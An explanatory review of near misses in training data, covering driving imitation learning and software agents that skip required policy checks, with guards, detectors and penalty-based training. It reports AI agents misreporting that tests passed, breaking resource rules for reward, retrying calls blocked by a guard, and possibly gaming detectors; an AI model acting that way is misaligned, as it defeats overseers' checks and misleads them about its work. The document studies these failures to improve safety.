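Lower weights suit uncertain labels. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes a method that estimates the likelihood c that an action is risky and multiplies that action's term in the training formula by 1 − c, so an action with an 80 per cent likelihood of risk gets a weight of 0.2. The paper also reports that giving a whole trajectory a single weight led to similar safety and performance in two simulated control tasks. In driving, a single weight would penalise a long, careful journey for one bad merge, so separate weights for each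 action are probably better.

Negative examples make use of the mistake instead of discarding it. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, trained a simulated car to follow a lane using 20 minutes of good driving and 40 minutes of deliberate swerving and drifting to the side. A human critic gave each action a score f between −1 and 1, and the training formula became

minimise f × (demonstrated steering angle − predicted angle)²

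A positive score pulls the prediction towards the demonstrated angle, and a negative one pushes it away. The car drove more than 1.5 times as long as one trained only on the positive examples before crashing or leaving the road.

But a negative example doesn't show what to do instead. In an example from Beck and colleagues, the only demonstrated angle is −1, with a score of −1, while the best angle is +1. If the system predicts −2, training pushes its prediction away from −1, towards −3 and beyond. Similarly, marking A's merge as bad doesn't show whether the system should accelerate, wait or join behind B.

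The fourth option is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the screening finds a crash that others averted. With the figures from the earlier reward example, the system would receive about 200 penalties in 10,000 merges, compared with an expected 0.2 crashes, so it would learn about the danger long before its first collision.

### A robot benchmark that counts only damage

Experiments with household robots show both that labels of this kind can work and what happens when they depend on actual harm. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gave each object in a simulated home a health score of 100, which fell after an impact, extreme heat or a spill. A robot trained on unfiltered demonstrations of wiping a countertop finished the task every time, but avoided significant damage in only 35 per cent of attempts.

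The researchers tried two filters. One removed every episode in which any object's health fell below 95. The other removed only steps that led to damage above a threshold within the next eight steps. Both made damage-free completion substantially more common across five tasks. In two tasks on a real robot, the robot finished safely in 65 per cent of trials after training with the episode filter, compared with 5 per cent after training on demonstrations recorded without damage feedback. Each method had only 20 trials, but the difference is large.

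Balaji and colleagues also subtracted damage from the reward of a robot moving a cup of water, which raised the rate of safe completion from 20 to 100 per cent.

Neither the filters nor the penalty would detect compensation. If a robot knocks a wine bottle off a shelf and someone catches it, the bottle's health stays at 100. The second filter is close to the right method because it traces damage back to the steps that caused it. A developer could apply it to near misses by replaying the episode without the catch and tracing the damage that results.

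### Imitation with a safety reward at Waymo

Waymo researchers had already combined imitation with a reward for safety. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into 10-second segments. The reward penalised leaving the road and coming within a set distance of another vehicle, 1 metre by default. This distance-based reward worked better overall than a simple penalty for collisions and leaving the road, provided the researchers chose its settings well.

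They also used near misses to select training scenes. A classifier predicted which segments would end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove them, and each method did best when trained on the 10 per cent of segments with the highest predicted risk. The classifier found scenes that were difficult for the software, but it did not check whether the human driver in the recording had relied on someone else to compensate.

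| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all test scenes | Progress compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Adding the reward cut failures (collisions or departures from the road) in the hardest scenes by 38 per cent compared with the better imitation method. Over all test scenes, it brought no clear improvement, and the car made less progress.

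The 1-metre margin would penalise A's merge only because B's driver reacted slowly, letting the gap shrink to 0.7 metres. If the driver had started braking after 0.25 seconds, the smallest gap would have been 4.7 metres and A would have lost no points. The reward improves on counting collisions, but it can still miss A's mistake when B's driver compensates for it.

### Learning from the cars nearby

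A self-driving car's sensors record many other drivers, and Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, used them as extra demonstrators. A vehicle qualified if it was visible throughout the scene, stayed within 50 metres of the recording car and remained on the drivable road. The researchers then favoured vehicles that turned more. They added up each vehicle's changes of heading, h, and chose it with a probability proportional to

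exp(h ÷ τ)

where a lower τ gives a stronger preference for turning.

This selection favours A over B. Suppose A's heading changes by 0.08 radians (about 5 degrees) as it moves over and by the same amount as it straightens, so h = 0.16. B brakes in a straight line, so h = 0. The algorithm is then about 1.4 times as likely to choose A as B when τ = 0.5, and about 5 times as likely when τ = 0.1. No step checks whether the chosen vehicle drove safely. Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drivers may have been unsafe and suggest filtering them out in future work.

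Even so, adding these drivers improved the results. With 10,000 original scenes, the system's score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 83.9 to 91.3 out of 100, and its score for keeping an adequate TTC rose from 74.9 to 82.6. With 100,000 scenes, the collision score rose from 91.2 to 93.8, but the TTC score barely changed. Unscreened drivers can therefore be useful demonstrators on balance. The researchers did not compare screened with unscreened drivers, so it is unknown how much more a safety filter would have helped. The preference for turning may not be necessary, since choosing vehicles uniformly worked slightly better with 10,000 scenes.

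### Using TTC and imposed braking in training

Some newer projects do check how close a demonstration came to a crash. *FeaXDrive2* (2026) searched 85,109 recorded scenes for those in which its planner would have collided or come close. It trained on the human driver's path in these scenes only if that path involved no collision, stayed on the road, passed a time-to-collision check and made reasonable progress. Only 25 candidate scenes failed this filter. The filter tests whether the demonstration was safe, but not whether the driver or other road users kept it safe.

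Using TTC can even put the label on the wrong driver. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, calculates TTC between a car and the nearest vehicle ahead. It classes an event as a near miss below 1 second and as unsafe below 0.5. In A's merge, the lowest TTC is 0.47 seconds, but only B has the other car in front, so B's braking would be labeled unsafe and A's merge safe. A developer who deleted unsafe driving using these labels would delete B's recovery while leaving A's mistake in the demonstrations.

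Other researchers include TTC in the training objective. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for generating realistic traffic, uses the penalty

max(0, (threshold − lowest TTC) ÷ threshold)

With a threshold of 3 seconds, the penalty for the merge would be 0.84 if B's driver reacted after 0.75 seconds and 0.58 if the driver reacted after 0.25 seconds. If the developer calculates the penalty for the pair, it is the same for both cars, so it doesn't identify the initiator.

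*How to Brake?* (2025) comes closer by training the middle car of three to brake in an emergency, with penalties based on time-to-collision (TTC) with both the car ahead and the car behind. The middle car is a responder to the car ahead and can become an initiator for the car behind, and the penalties cover both roles.

The most direct measure of imposed risk is in Koev's (2026) master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*. Koev penalises a simulated car for speed that its neighbours lose while it approaches or crosses a junction. Losses of up to 1 m/s per step carry no penalty, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 5 m/s. With one-second steps, A's penalty for B's braking would be 0.3 in the first second after the merge and 1 in the next.

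Koev's penalty applies to the car that made others slow down, which is the right car to penalise in A's merge. But the method doesn't test whether the neighbour had to slow, or whether it slowed for another reason. It would also miss a cautious driver who eases off early, because that driver never slows by more than 1 m/s in a step.

None of these projects assigns both roles and then uses A's action as a bad example and B's as a good one. *How to Brake?* and Koev's thesis consider the effect on others only through the learner's reward, and neither screens human recordings for mistakes that other people corrected.

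### Takeovers as labels

Another line of research separates a mistake from its correction by recording who intervened. In Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues' *HG-DAgger*, a human expert watches a learning system drive, takes over when it enters an unsafe situation, and guides it back to safety. The method adds only the expert's actions during the recovery to the training data, so it keeps the responder's demonstration and omits the initiator's mistake.

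In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) also use the mistake. During a takeover, they record both the human's action and the action the system would have taken. They assign +1 to the human's action and −1 to the system's, and a standard learning rule spreads these values to other steps. They say most takeovers happen when the system is close to an accident or driving poorly.

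They first considered rewarding each human action with +1. The system learned to drive badly so that the human would take over and earn it more points. A developer who rewarded good recoveries from near misses could create the same incentive. For instance, a car might tailgate to earn points for braking sharply. Using B's braking as an example to imitate in that situation is safer than rewarding it.

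Braking by B's driver can serve as a similar label but is less informative. A supervisor takes over because of what the system is doing, whereas B's driver may be braking for an unrelated reason. The supervisor also demonstrates what the system should have done in the same position. B's braking shows only that A needed help, so the better action for A has to come from another driver or a planner.

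The absence of a reaction is also less informative. Peng and colleagues treat a lack of intervention as approval, which is reasonable when a supervisor is watching. In traffic, no reaction may mean that the lane was empty or that someone slowed early and gently.

Researchers have also tried to automate the timing of takeovers. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a system to decide when to ask for help, and its requests produced demonstrations at least as useful as those from continuous human supervision. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an expert program takes over a simulated car shortly before it would be too late to prevent a crash. This timing produces demonstrations of difficult recoveries, as B's driver did.

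### When testing hides the problem again

A system that has learned A's merge may still pass its tests, depending on how the other cars behave. Many tests replay the surrounding traffic exactly as recorded. If the system repeats A's merge in such a test, B brakes at the right moment because it did so in the recording. But if the system merges even 0.5 m/s slower than A did, the recorded braking is no longer enough and B hits it.

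If the system merges where the human driver waited, B doesn't brake. Replay can therefore understate the danger of a mistake in the recording and overstate the danger of a new manoeuvre. In the Waymo study, the researchers examined 40 failures of the system trained with imitation and reward. In 15 of them, another vehicle hit the system's car because the car had left the recorded path. Some of these collisions may be false alarms, because a real driver would have reacted, but others could show that the system relies on other people to brake.

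Test designers often remove such collisions from the score. As *MORE* (2026) explains, the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark, replays traffic that does not react to the tested car and penalises only collisions for which the tested car is at fault. That is fair if a replayed car drives into the tested car while it is stationary. But if the scoring rule assigns fault to the rear car in every rear-end collision, the tested car will also go unpenalised when it causes one by merging unsafely.

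The alternative is to simulate drivers who react, but they may react too well. If a simulated B brakes as soon as A moves over, it needs to decelerate at only 2.7 m/s². The human drivers in the reaction-time example take an average of 0.75 seconds to react, and about a third of them would hit A. In one of Koev's small simulations, the other vehicle always waited if moving would cause a collision, and the system trained to be selfish learned to drive straight through the junction.

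*SimScale* (2025), which generates practice scenes for driving systems, also uses rule-based cars, and its developers acknowledge that this limits the variety of scenarios. Giving simulated drivers a realistic range of reaction times would help.

A developer could also run each test twice, once with reactive traffic and once with the nearest car holding its speed for a second or two. A system that is safe only in the first run depends on other cars compensating for it, just as some of the drones depended on their safety filter.

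### How NAVSIM treats human violations

NAVSIM deals with unsafe demonstrations in two ways. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes removing scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 0.8 out of 1. The score, as *MORE* gives it, is

NC × DAC × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

where NC and DAC check for at-fault collisions and staying on the road. A driver who fails the TTC check can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so the filter should remove the scene. This deletes the whole clip, including any good recovery. If B carried the recorder, B's braking would be lost. If A carried it and the TTC check looked only ahead, the unsafe merge would stay.

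The second version does not deduct points for violations that the human driver also committed. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced this rule to avoid penalising reasonable manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. It also replaced the replayed vehicles with reactive ones. But under the scoring rule, a system loses no points for failing the TTC check if the human driver made an unsafe merge that failed it too.

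The rule also affects training. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of labels that score 16,384 possible paths in each of 103,288 scenes. If the human driver failed a check, the label generator marked every path as passing it. In 10.9 per cent of scenes, this erased a distinction that training would have used.

Most of these cases involved lane keeping. The rule excused TTC violations in only 18 scenes and collisions in 10, probably because the earlier filter had already removed most of them. The rule therefore hides few near misses in this dataset, but it could hide many in an unfiltered one.

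Guo, Yang and colleagues also continued training a published model with the original labels restored. On scenes where the rule had waived the human driver's penalty, the model's lane-keeping score rose by 2.5 to 3.5 points when they scored it without that rule. Its successive plans became less consistent, and its overall score did not clearly change.

Forgiving a system for failing checks that the human failed too can also reward errors that no driver made. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that some software installations produced unstable simulations of both the human's path and the tested system's. Because the human's path failed the checks, the system received credit for its own failures. A safer rule would leave a check out of the score when the human's path fails it, and send the scene to a reviewer.

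### Timid driving, lost recoveries and missing cars

Penalising every reaction by other drivers can produce a car that hardly moves. In Koev's main simulator, a version trained to balance its own progress against its effect on others crashed in 23 per cent of runs and ran out of time in 32 per cent, compared with 29 and 16 per cent for the selfish version. Even the version with no social penalty ran out of time in 58 per cent of runs, so the penalty isn't the only cause of slow driving. The demonstrations were synthetic, and these crash rates are far too high for a real car.

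The avoidance training in *OnCue* also reduced progress, and removing examples of the car standing still did not fix this. But slower driving explains only part of the drop in collisions. In tests where the retrained model travelled at least as far as the other copy when no hazard appeared, its collision rate was still 35 points lower.

A developer can limit timidity by allowing manoeuvres that make other drivers brake somewhat. Regulation 157's braking limit, for instance, would not penalise ordinary cooperation but would still count A's merge as unsafe. Drivers also need examples of how to join dense traffic safely, such as matching speed before moving over.

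Strict filters can discard the recoveries that make a system safer. In an experiment cited by Guo, Yang and colleagues, Zimmerlin and colleagues (2024) changed how an expert program braked for pedestrians in a simulator. The expert hit pedestrians as often as before, but systems trained on its new demonstrations hit them about a quarter as often. A demonstrator's collision record therefore doesn't show how useful its braking is to a learner.

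Screening also fails if the sensors miss the car behind. Labelling A's merge unsafe does little to help a system that can't detect B, because the view from the front could look the same when the lane is empty. The system might learn to avoid merging altogether. *RoG-DAgger* deals with a similar problem by keeping the moments before a collision only if the other road user is visible to the camera.

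A limited sensor range is especially likely to hide early compensation. The cautious version of B's driver began slowing down 76 metres behind A, beyond the 50-metre limit that Sonmez and colleagues used. By the time B came within that range, it had lost most of its extra speed, so a replay that started there would not produce a crash.

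## Finding unpunished unsafe actions in the records of software agents

A software agent's record consists of messages and tool calls, which are structured commands that a language model writes and an ordinary program carries out. It contains no positions or speeds for an analyst to replay. An agent working for an airline might look up a booking with one call, read the program's answer, and then cancel the booking with a second call. Only the second call changes the airline's database.

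Developers often test software agents by checking whether the database ends in the right state. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning, and the airline allows cancellations within 24 hours. One agent looks up the booking time before cancelling, while another takes the customer's word for it. If the customer is telling the truth, both agents leave the same database, pass the test and earn the same outcome reward. A system that imitated these runs would learn to cancel whether or not it has checked the booking time.

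The software agent's record shows whether the agent looked before acting. In that respect it is better than the record from car A, which doesn't include the driver's glances in the mirror.

### Detecting skipped checks

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, built a detector for cases like the careless cancellation. They count a run as a near miss if the agent changed the database without obtaining a fact that company policy required it to check, and the database still ended in the correct state. The detector works as follows:

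1. A language model turns the written policy into guard code, which consists of short Python functions that test whether a change is allowed. For a cancellation, one function looks up the booking time and tests whether it was less than 24 hours ago.
2. The detector finds each state-changing call in a recorded run and executes the guard code with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard code looks something up, the detector searches the earlier part of the record for the same look-up, or for another that would have supplied the same fact. A list of all the customer's bookings, for instance, could also contain the booking time.
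4. If the detector finds no such call, it concludes that the agent acted without the fact.

The customer's own statement does not count as a source, because the customer could be mistaken or lying.

Finding equivalent look-ups is the hard part. Rabinovich and colleagues tried using a language model to read each record, and using one to write search code in advance. To check the results, one of them annotated about 400 runs, half by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 and half by one based on Kimi K2.5. Each agent had near misses in 7 per cent of its runs. In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were real near misses, and recall is the share of real near misses that the detector found.

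| Search method | Precision, Claude / Kimi runs | Recall, Claude / Kimi runs |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41% / 35% | 100% / 100% |
| Record read by GPT-5.1-Codex | 100% / 100% | 71% / 100% |
| Record read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% / 74% | 78% / 100% |

GPT-5.1-Codex's code often missed look-ups that were there. With that code, the detector would have reported near misses in 17 and 20 per cent of runs instead of 7. Anyone who reuses the method should therefore test the search code on hand-labelled runs first.

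The perfect score for Claude's code is less reliable than it looks because it rests on about 28 near misses, and the researchers picked this method after comparing all four on the same runs. There was also only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed.

In the main experiment, six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, giving 200 runs per model. The tasks came from a corrected version of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs, and another language model played the customer.

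| Model | Runs with a state-changing call | Near misses among those runs | Wrong final state, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 40.5% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% | 61.1% |

Near misses occurred in 8 to 17 per cent of the runs in which an agent changed something. GPT-5 chat had 17 near misses and GPT-oss-120b had 8, so part of the gap could be chance. Frequent failure also lowers a model's rate, because only a run with the correct final state can be a near miss, but the percentage is a share of all runs with a state-changing call, including failed ones. Qwen failed many runs, which partly explains its low rate.

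Agents most often skipped a check when changing a customer's flights, usually by not confirming that the new flight was available. The benchmark had no tool for checking a flight's status until Rabinovich and colleagues added one, although a flight search could have shown whether the flight was available. In other cases, agents relied on the payment method in the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

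These results come from one benchmark with simulated customers, and any error in the guard code carries over into the count. Stronger successors to all six models have since come out, so the rates may differ today.

### What averted the harm

An agent that skips a check is lucky if the customer is truthful, like a driver who merges without looking and finds the lane empty. The customer doesn't react to the agent's mistake, so nobody compensates for it. In another example from Rabinovich and colleagues, a caller booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly all agents skip the membership check, which loses the clinic money only if the caller is lying.

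A database acts as a safeguard when it refuses an invalid call, and *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes two examples. PolicyGuard is a second language model that reads the conversation before each state-changing call and either approves the call or blocks it with advice. In one run, the agent claimed that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and PolicyGuard approved the call, but the database rejected it because the balance was too low. In the other, PolicyGuard accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed on the requested date, but the database could not find the flight. Neither call changed anything, and both tasks earned full reward in all four attempts.

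Tools differ in how well they guard against unsafe actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) point out in *Reason Less, Verify More* that τ²-bench's airline cancellation tool carries out a well-formed request even if the policy forbids it, whereas a retail tool that checks its own conditions refuses such a request. An agent could therefore make forbidden calls without consequence in one system and cause damage in another. The absence of an error message is weak evidence of safety. In 78 per cent of the airline tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini failed, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error.

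A colleague who reverses an agent's change compensates for it. Suppose an agent deletes a shared configuration file, and a colleague restores it from the version history before the next program needs it. The agent's run had ended with a pass an hour earlier, and the restoration appears only in the version history, under the colleague's name.

| What averted the harm | Example | Sign in the agent's own record |
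|---|---|---|
| Luck | The customer told the truth | A missing look-up |
| Safeguard | The database refused the call | An error message |
| Recovery | The agent noticed its mistake and reversed it | A later change that restores the old state |
| Compensation | A colleague restored the file | Often none |

The IBM detector searches for required look-ups that the agent skipped, so it finds cases where the agent avoided harm by luck. It would miss the deleted file unless the policy required a check that the agent had skipped. To find cases where other people compensated for the agent's mistake, a developer has to link the agent's record to the version history and look for changes that people later reversed.

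Even automated corrections can be missing from an agent's trajectories. When PolicyGuard blocks a call, its software deletes the call from the trajectory and records the block in a separate log. This partly helps imitation, because the bad call is no longer there to copy. But an analyst who read only the trajectories would not see how often the agent had needed help.

Agents in a team might also check less when someone else might do it. Adding a reviewer could therefore catch some of an agent's mistakes but also make that agent more careless.

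### Near misses with a guard in place

In the PolicyGuard study, Kang and colleagues adapted the IBM measure to count individual calls instead of runs. On airline tasks that required a change, they measured the share of executed state-changing calls for which the agent had skipped a required look-up:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
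| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

ToolGuard, which produces the guard code for the IBM detector, was used here to block calls before they happened, and it raised the rate for all three agents. Kang and colleagues suggest that after ToolGuard blocked a call, the agents changed the arguments and tried again without doing the look-up. But ToolGuard also looks up the facts itself before it lets a call through, so many of these calls were probably safe while it was running. The agents relied on the guard to do the checking, much as some of the drones relied on their safety filter.

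The same three researchers later built a system that guides the agent through the whole procedure. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, turned each policy into a graph of required steps. After every message from the customer, a second model finds the first step that the agent has not completed and tells the agent what to do next. They repeated the per-call count with a GPT-5.4 agent, this time including only runs that ended correctly:

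| Type of task | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Telecom | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PolicyGuide had the lowest rate on airline and retail tasks. PolicyGuard lowered the airline rate in its own study but raised it in the later one. The later study leaves out failed runs, and PolicyGuard changes which runs fail. For example, if it helps a run that skipped look-ups reach the right result, those skipped look-ups are then counted. A developer comparing guards should therefore report the rate both with and without failed runs.

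The detector covers only the agent's look-ups, so the telecom zeros don't show that agents followed the policy. Telecom support depends on doing things in the right order, such as diagnosing a fault before fixing it and testing the phone afterwards. Two authors separately wrote rules for the required order, reconciled them, and applied them to 160 runs for each system. Without a guard, 79 runs reached the correct result, but only 28 of those followed every required step. With PolicyGuide, 142 runs succeeded and 90 of those followed every step, so more than a third of the successful runs still broke the procedure.

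### Training on the path as well as the result

A developer who can detect a skipped check can also penalise it. Many language-model agents learn from groups of attempts at the same task, and training favours an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. Suppose four attempts all cancel a booking correctly, but one skips the look-up. If the reward depends only on the outcome, each attempt scores 1, which is also the average, so the agent learns nothing from the group. A penalty of 0.2 for the careless attempt lowers the average to 0.95. The careful attempts are then 0.05 above average and the careless one is 0.15 below, so training makes skipping the look-up less likely.

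Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use this reasoning to argue for penalising bad steps while still rewarding the result. Their method attaches the penalty to the action that broke a rule instead of spreading it over the whole attempt. They tested it on tasks in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, types commands into a real computer system. Fixed rules detected destructive commands, such as deleting whole folders or a database. Averaged over five training runs, the results were:

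| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty cut violations by a factor of nearly six, and the difference in task success was within the variation between training runs. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't reduce violations by doing less. But both versions failed at nearly nine tasks in ten. The penalty might reduce success more for an agent that usually succeeds, because avoiding a risky shortcut could make it fail tasks it would otherwise complete.

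The same approach fails without an outcome reward. In a separate experiment on theorem proving, Li and Shi trained a model only with penalties for errors. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. They also used a copy of the model to judge violations. The judge caught every violation, and only about 6 per cent of its reports were false, yet training with it produced no successful agents. Fixed rules with the same penalty worked better, although success varied greatly between runs.

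The approach also failed to improve results on airline customer service, the setting in which Rabinovich and colleagues found near misses. The agent's average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with an outcome reward alone, but only from 0.10 to 0.35 with added rules about which changes the policy allows. More general rules, such as reading a record before changing it, made the agent stop attempting changes. Li and Shi explain that the remaining difficulty is working out which permitted change the customer wants, and rules can't settle that. The comparison measures task reward, so it doesn't show whether the rules made the agent skip fewer checks.

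Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, examined what happens when breaking a rule does more useful work. In one constructed task, an agent completes computing jobs and has a limited allowance of requests to an outside service. Nothing stops it from exceeding the allowance, and extra requests produce more real output. Shen trained one version of a small model on the task reward alone, and another on

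task reward − λ × (1 if the run contains any violation, otherwise 0)

with λ = 1. In theory, the best rule-abiding strategy wins only if λ is larger than the extra reward available from breaking the rule. The penalty stays even if the agent later repairs the damage, so a good final state can't hide an earlier violation. But a second violation in the same run costs nothing more.

| With a limited allowance | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
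|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, out of 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Training on the task reward made the agent more productive but much less compliant. Under the limit, the agent trained with the penalty did hardly more work than the untrained model. When Shen raised the allowance, however, its output rose to 0.965, compared with 0.834 for the untrained model. It had learned to use extra requests when they were allowed.

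An agent can develop the habit even when only some of its training tasks reward rule-breaking. In another experiment, only a quarter of the tasks rewarded it, but after 128 training updates the agent gained from a violation in 97.9 per cent of restricted test runs.

Shen's other tasks include a closer match for the careless cancellation. An agent prepares correct work, but the owner then changes the validation rule or replaces an approval, so the agent has to renew its report and approval before publishing. On 32 new tasks of this kind, the agents trained with and without the penalty both did all the work correctly, so a test of the finished work would have scored them equally. But the agent trained with the penalty also met the changed requirements in 89.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 53.1 per cent for the one trained on task reward alone. Both had trained on resource allowances and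 had never seen these release tasks, so the caution carried over to a new kind of rule. However, Shen designed the tasks so that a program could detect every violation, which may not be possible in real workplaces.

In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) began by running a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in 2,017 computer environments and having other models find and classify its wrong steps. Eight kinds of mistake accounted for 52.1 per cent of the 12,746 wrong steps. The most common was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that they had passed when it hadn't run them. An outcome reward can't punish such a claim if the work happens to be correct.

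Training restarted the agent just before one of these mistakes. An attempt earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a language-model judge found that the agent had avoided the mistake. In situations held out from training, the agent repeated the measured mistakes 43 to 57 per cent less often, depending on which of two judges counted them.

Its general performance improved too. On one benchmark it scored 51.8 per cent, compared with 47.4 for TMax-4B, which other researchers trained from the same model using many more environments and nearly three times as many attempts. On a harder benchmark the scores were 21.3 and 20.6 per cent, too close to show which agent is better. MiRL also beat three other training methods given the same number of environments, by at least 4.2 points on the easier benchmark and 2.2 on the harder one. Tian and colleagues used the easier benchmark to choose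 which saved version of the agent to report, as TMax's developers had done, so the harder one is the less biased test.

### Traffic measures for agent records

These projects label actions by comparing them with a rule or a known type of mistake. Traffic engineers also measure how close an event came to harm, and their measures have possible counterparts for software agents:

| Traffic measure | Possible counterpart | Status |
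|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | Steps left before irreversible harm | A suggestion only |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) | Effort needed to undo the action in time | A suggestion only |
| Evasive action | Refused calls and reversed changes | Refusals in use, reversals a suggestion |
| Counterfactual replay | Rerunning the event without the safeguard or reviewer | Parts in use |

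Suppose an agent overwrites a company's price list at 9:00, and a program sends out invoices based on it at 10:00. The counterpart of TTC is the hour, or the number of steps, left before the invoices go out. Clock time works better here because the agent's steps can take anywhere from a second to several minutes. The time left is easy to calculate when the invoices go out on a schedule, but if the agent itself would send them, an analyst has to predict its behaviour. One way is to rerun the agent many times from the moment of the mistake and record how many steps it takes before doing something irreversible. TTC is much easier to calculate and check because it needs only positions and speeds.

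For DRAC, the counterpart could be

effort ratio = time needed to undo the change ÷ time left before harm

If restoring the price list takes 20 minutes, the ratio at 9:00 is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. By 9:45 it is 20 ÷ 15, or 1.33, and no one can restore the list in time. Like DRAC, the ratio rises until somebody responds. To judge the agent, an analyst should therefore calculate the ratio at the moment of the mistake, after subtracting a standard time for someone to notice from the time available. With 30 minutes for noticing, the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The measure does not work for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending confidential data to a stranger, or for cases where the customer was truthful, because there is nothing to undo.

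Refused calls are the closest match to evasive action, and like hard braking they can be unnecessary. PolicyGuard once blocked a booking change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of the single word "yes". Reddy and colleagues put four fixed checks in front of the airline tools, which raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. One check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but another was right only 5 per cent of the time, so most of its refusals would be wrong training labels. A developer should therefore measure each check's precision before using its log. Reversed changes need the same care, since a colleague may restore an old file only because the plan changed.

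An analyst could check whether an unsafe action would have led to harm by replaying events without the reviewer's correction. The analyst would restore a copy of the system to the moment before the reviewer acted, then let the other programs carry on. The copy must have no connection to real customers or payments, because the replay could otherwise cause real harm.

Restoring the system is difficult. Tian and colleagues tried to rebuild the moments before 640 mistakes by rerunning all the earlier commands in a fresh environment. They kept a case only if every command gave exactly the same output as before, and 219 cases (34 per cent) passed. Some of the rejected cases may have differed only in harmless details, such as the time of day. Saving a copy of the system before every state-changing call would avoid the problem but would take a lot of storage.

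Testing whether an agent was merely lucky requires a different replay, in which the customer lies. Researchers already run similar tests, though not as replays of recorded near misses. The PolicyGuide study by Kang and colleagues used CRAFT, a test in which simulated customers make false claims to get changes they aren't entitled to. Across 20 airline tasks, the customers succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts without a guard, 12.5 per cent with PolicyGuard and 8.7 per cent with PolicyGuide. Rerunning each near miss with a customer who lies about the fact the agent failed to check would show which skipped look-ups were dangerous.

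### Where the analogy fails

Traffic engineers can use distance and speed to measure how close a near miss came to a crash. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 45 metres in 1.5 seconds whatever the traffic rules are, and a gap of 0.7 metres is closer to a crash than a gap of 5 metres. Skipped look-ups have no comparable scale, and the IBM detector gives only a yes or no, so it treats a missed check on a refund of thousands of dollars the same as one on a seat change.

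Traffic engineers can also test their measures of near misses against crashes, but there is little comparable evidence for software agents. Rabinovich and colleagues compared near misses with outright policy violations across six models and found no clear relationship. GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of violations and the highest rate of near misses. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but it isn't safe to assume that a model with fewer near misses will cause less harm.

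A detector built from a written policy can find only what the policy covers. An airline's booking rules may not mention emailing the passenger list to an outsider, because no employee would think of doing it. Translating the policy into a checklist loses more. The PolicyGuard study audited a checklist that a language model had written from the airline's 43 requirements and found 34 fully covered, 8 partly covered and one missing, a ban on changing cabin class after part of the journey. The checklist also gave the wrong free baggage allowance for some passengers. By contrast, a surrogate measure such as DRAC would flag A's merge even if no law forbade it.

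Agents may also learn to satisfy the detector without becoming safer. The IBM detector checks only whether the agent looked up the booking time. If a developer penalised missing look-ups, an agent could request every available record before each change, ignore the answers and score perfectly. MiRL's judge checks only the five steps after the restart, so it would miss a mistake on the sixth. PolicyGuide's block on unauthorised changes applies only once after each customer message. In 13 test cases, researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked change immediately, and the change went through every time, so an agent trained with this guard could learn to retry blocked changes.

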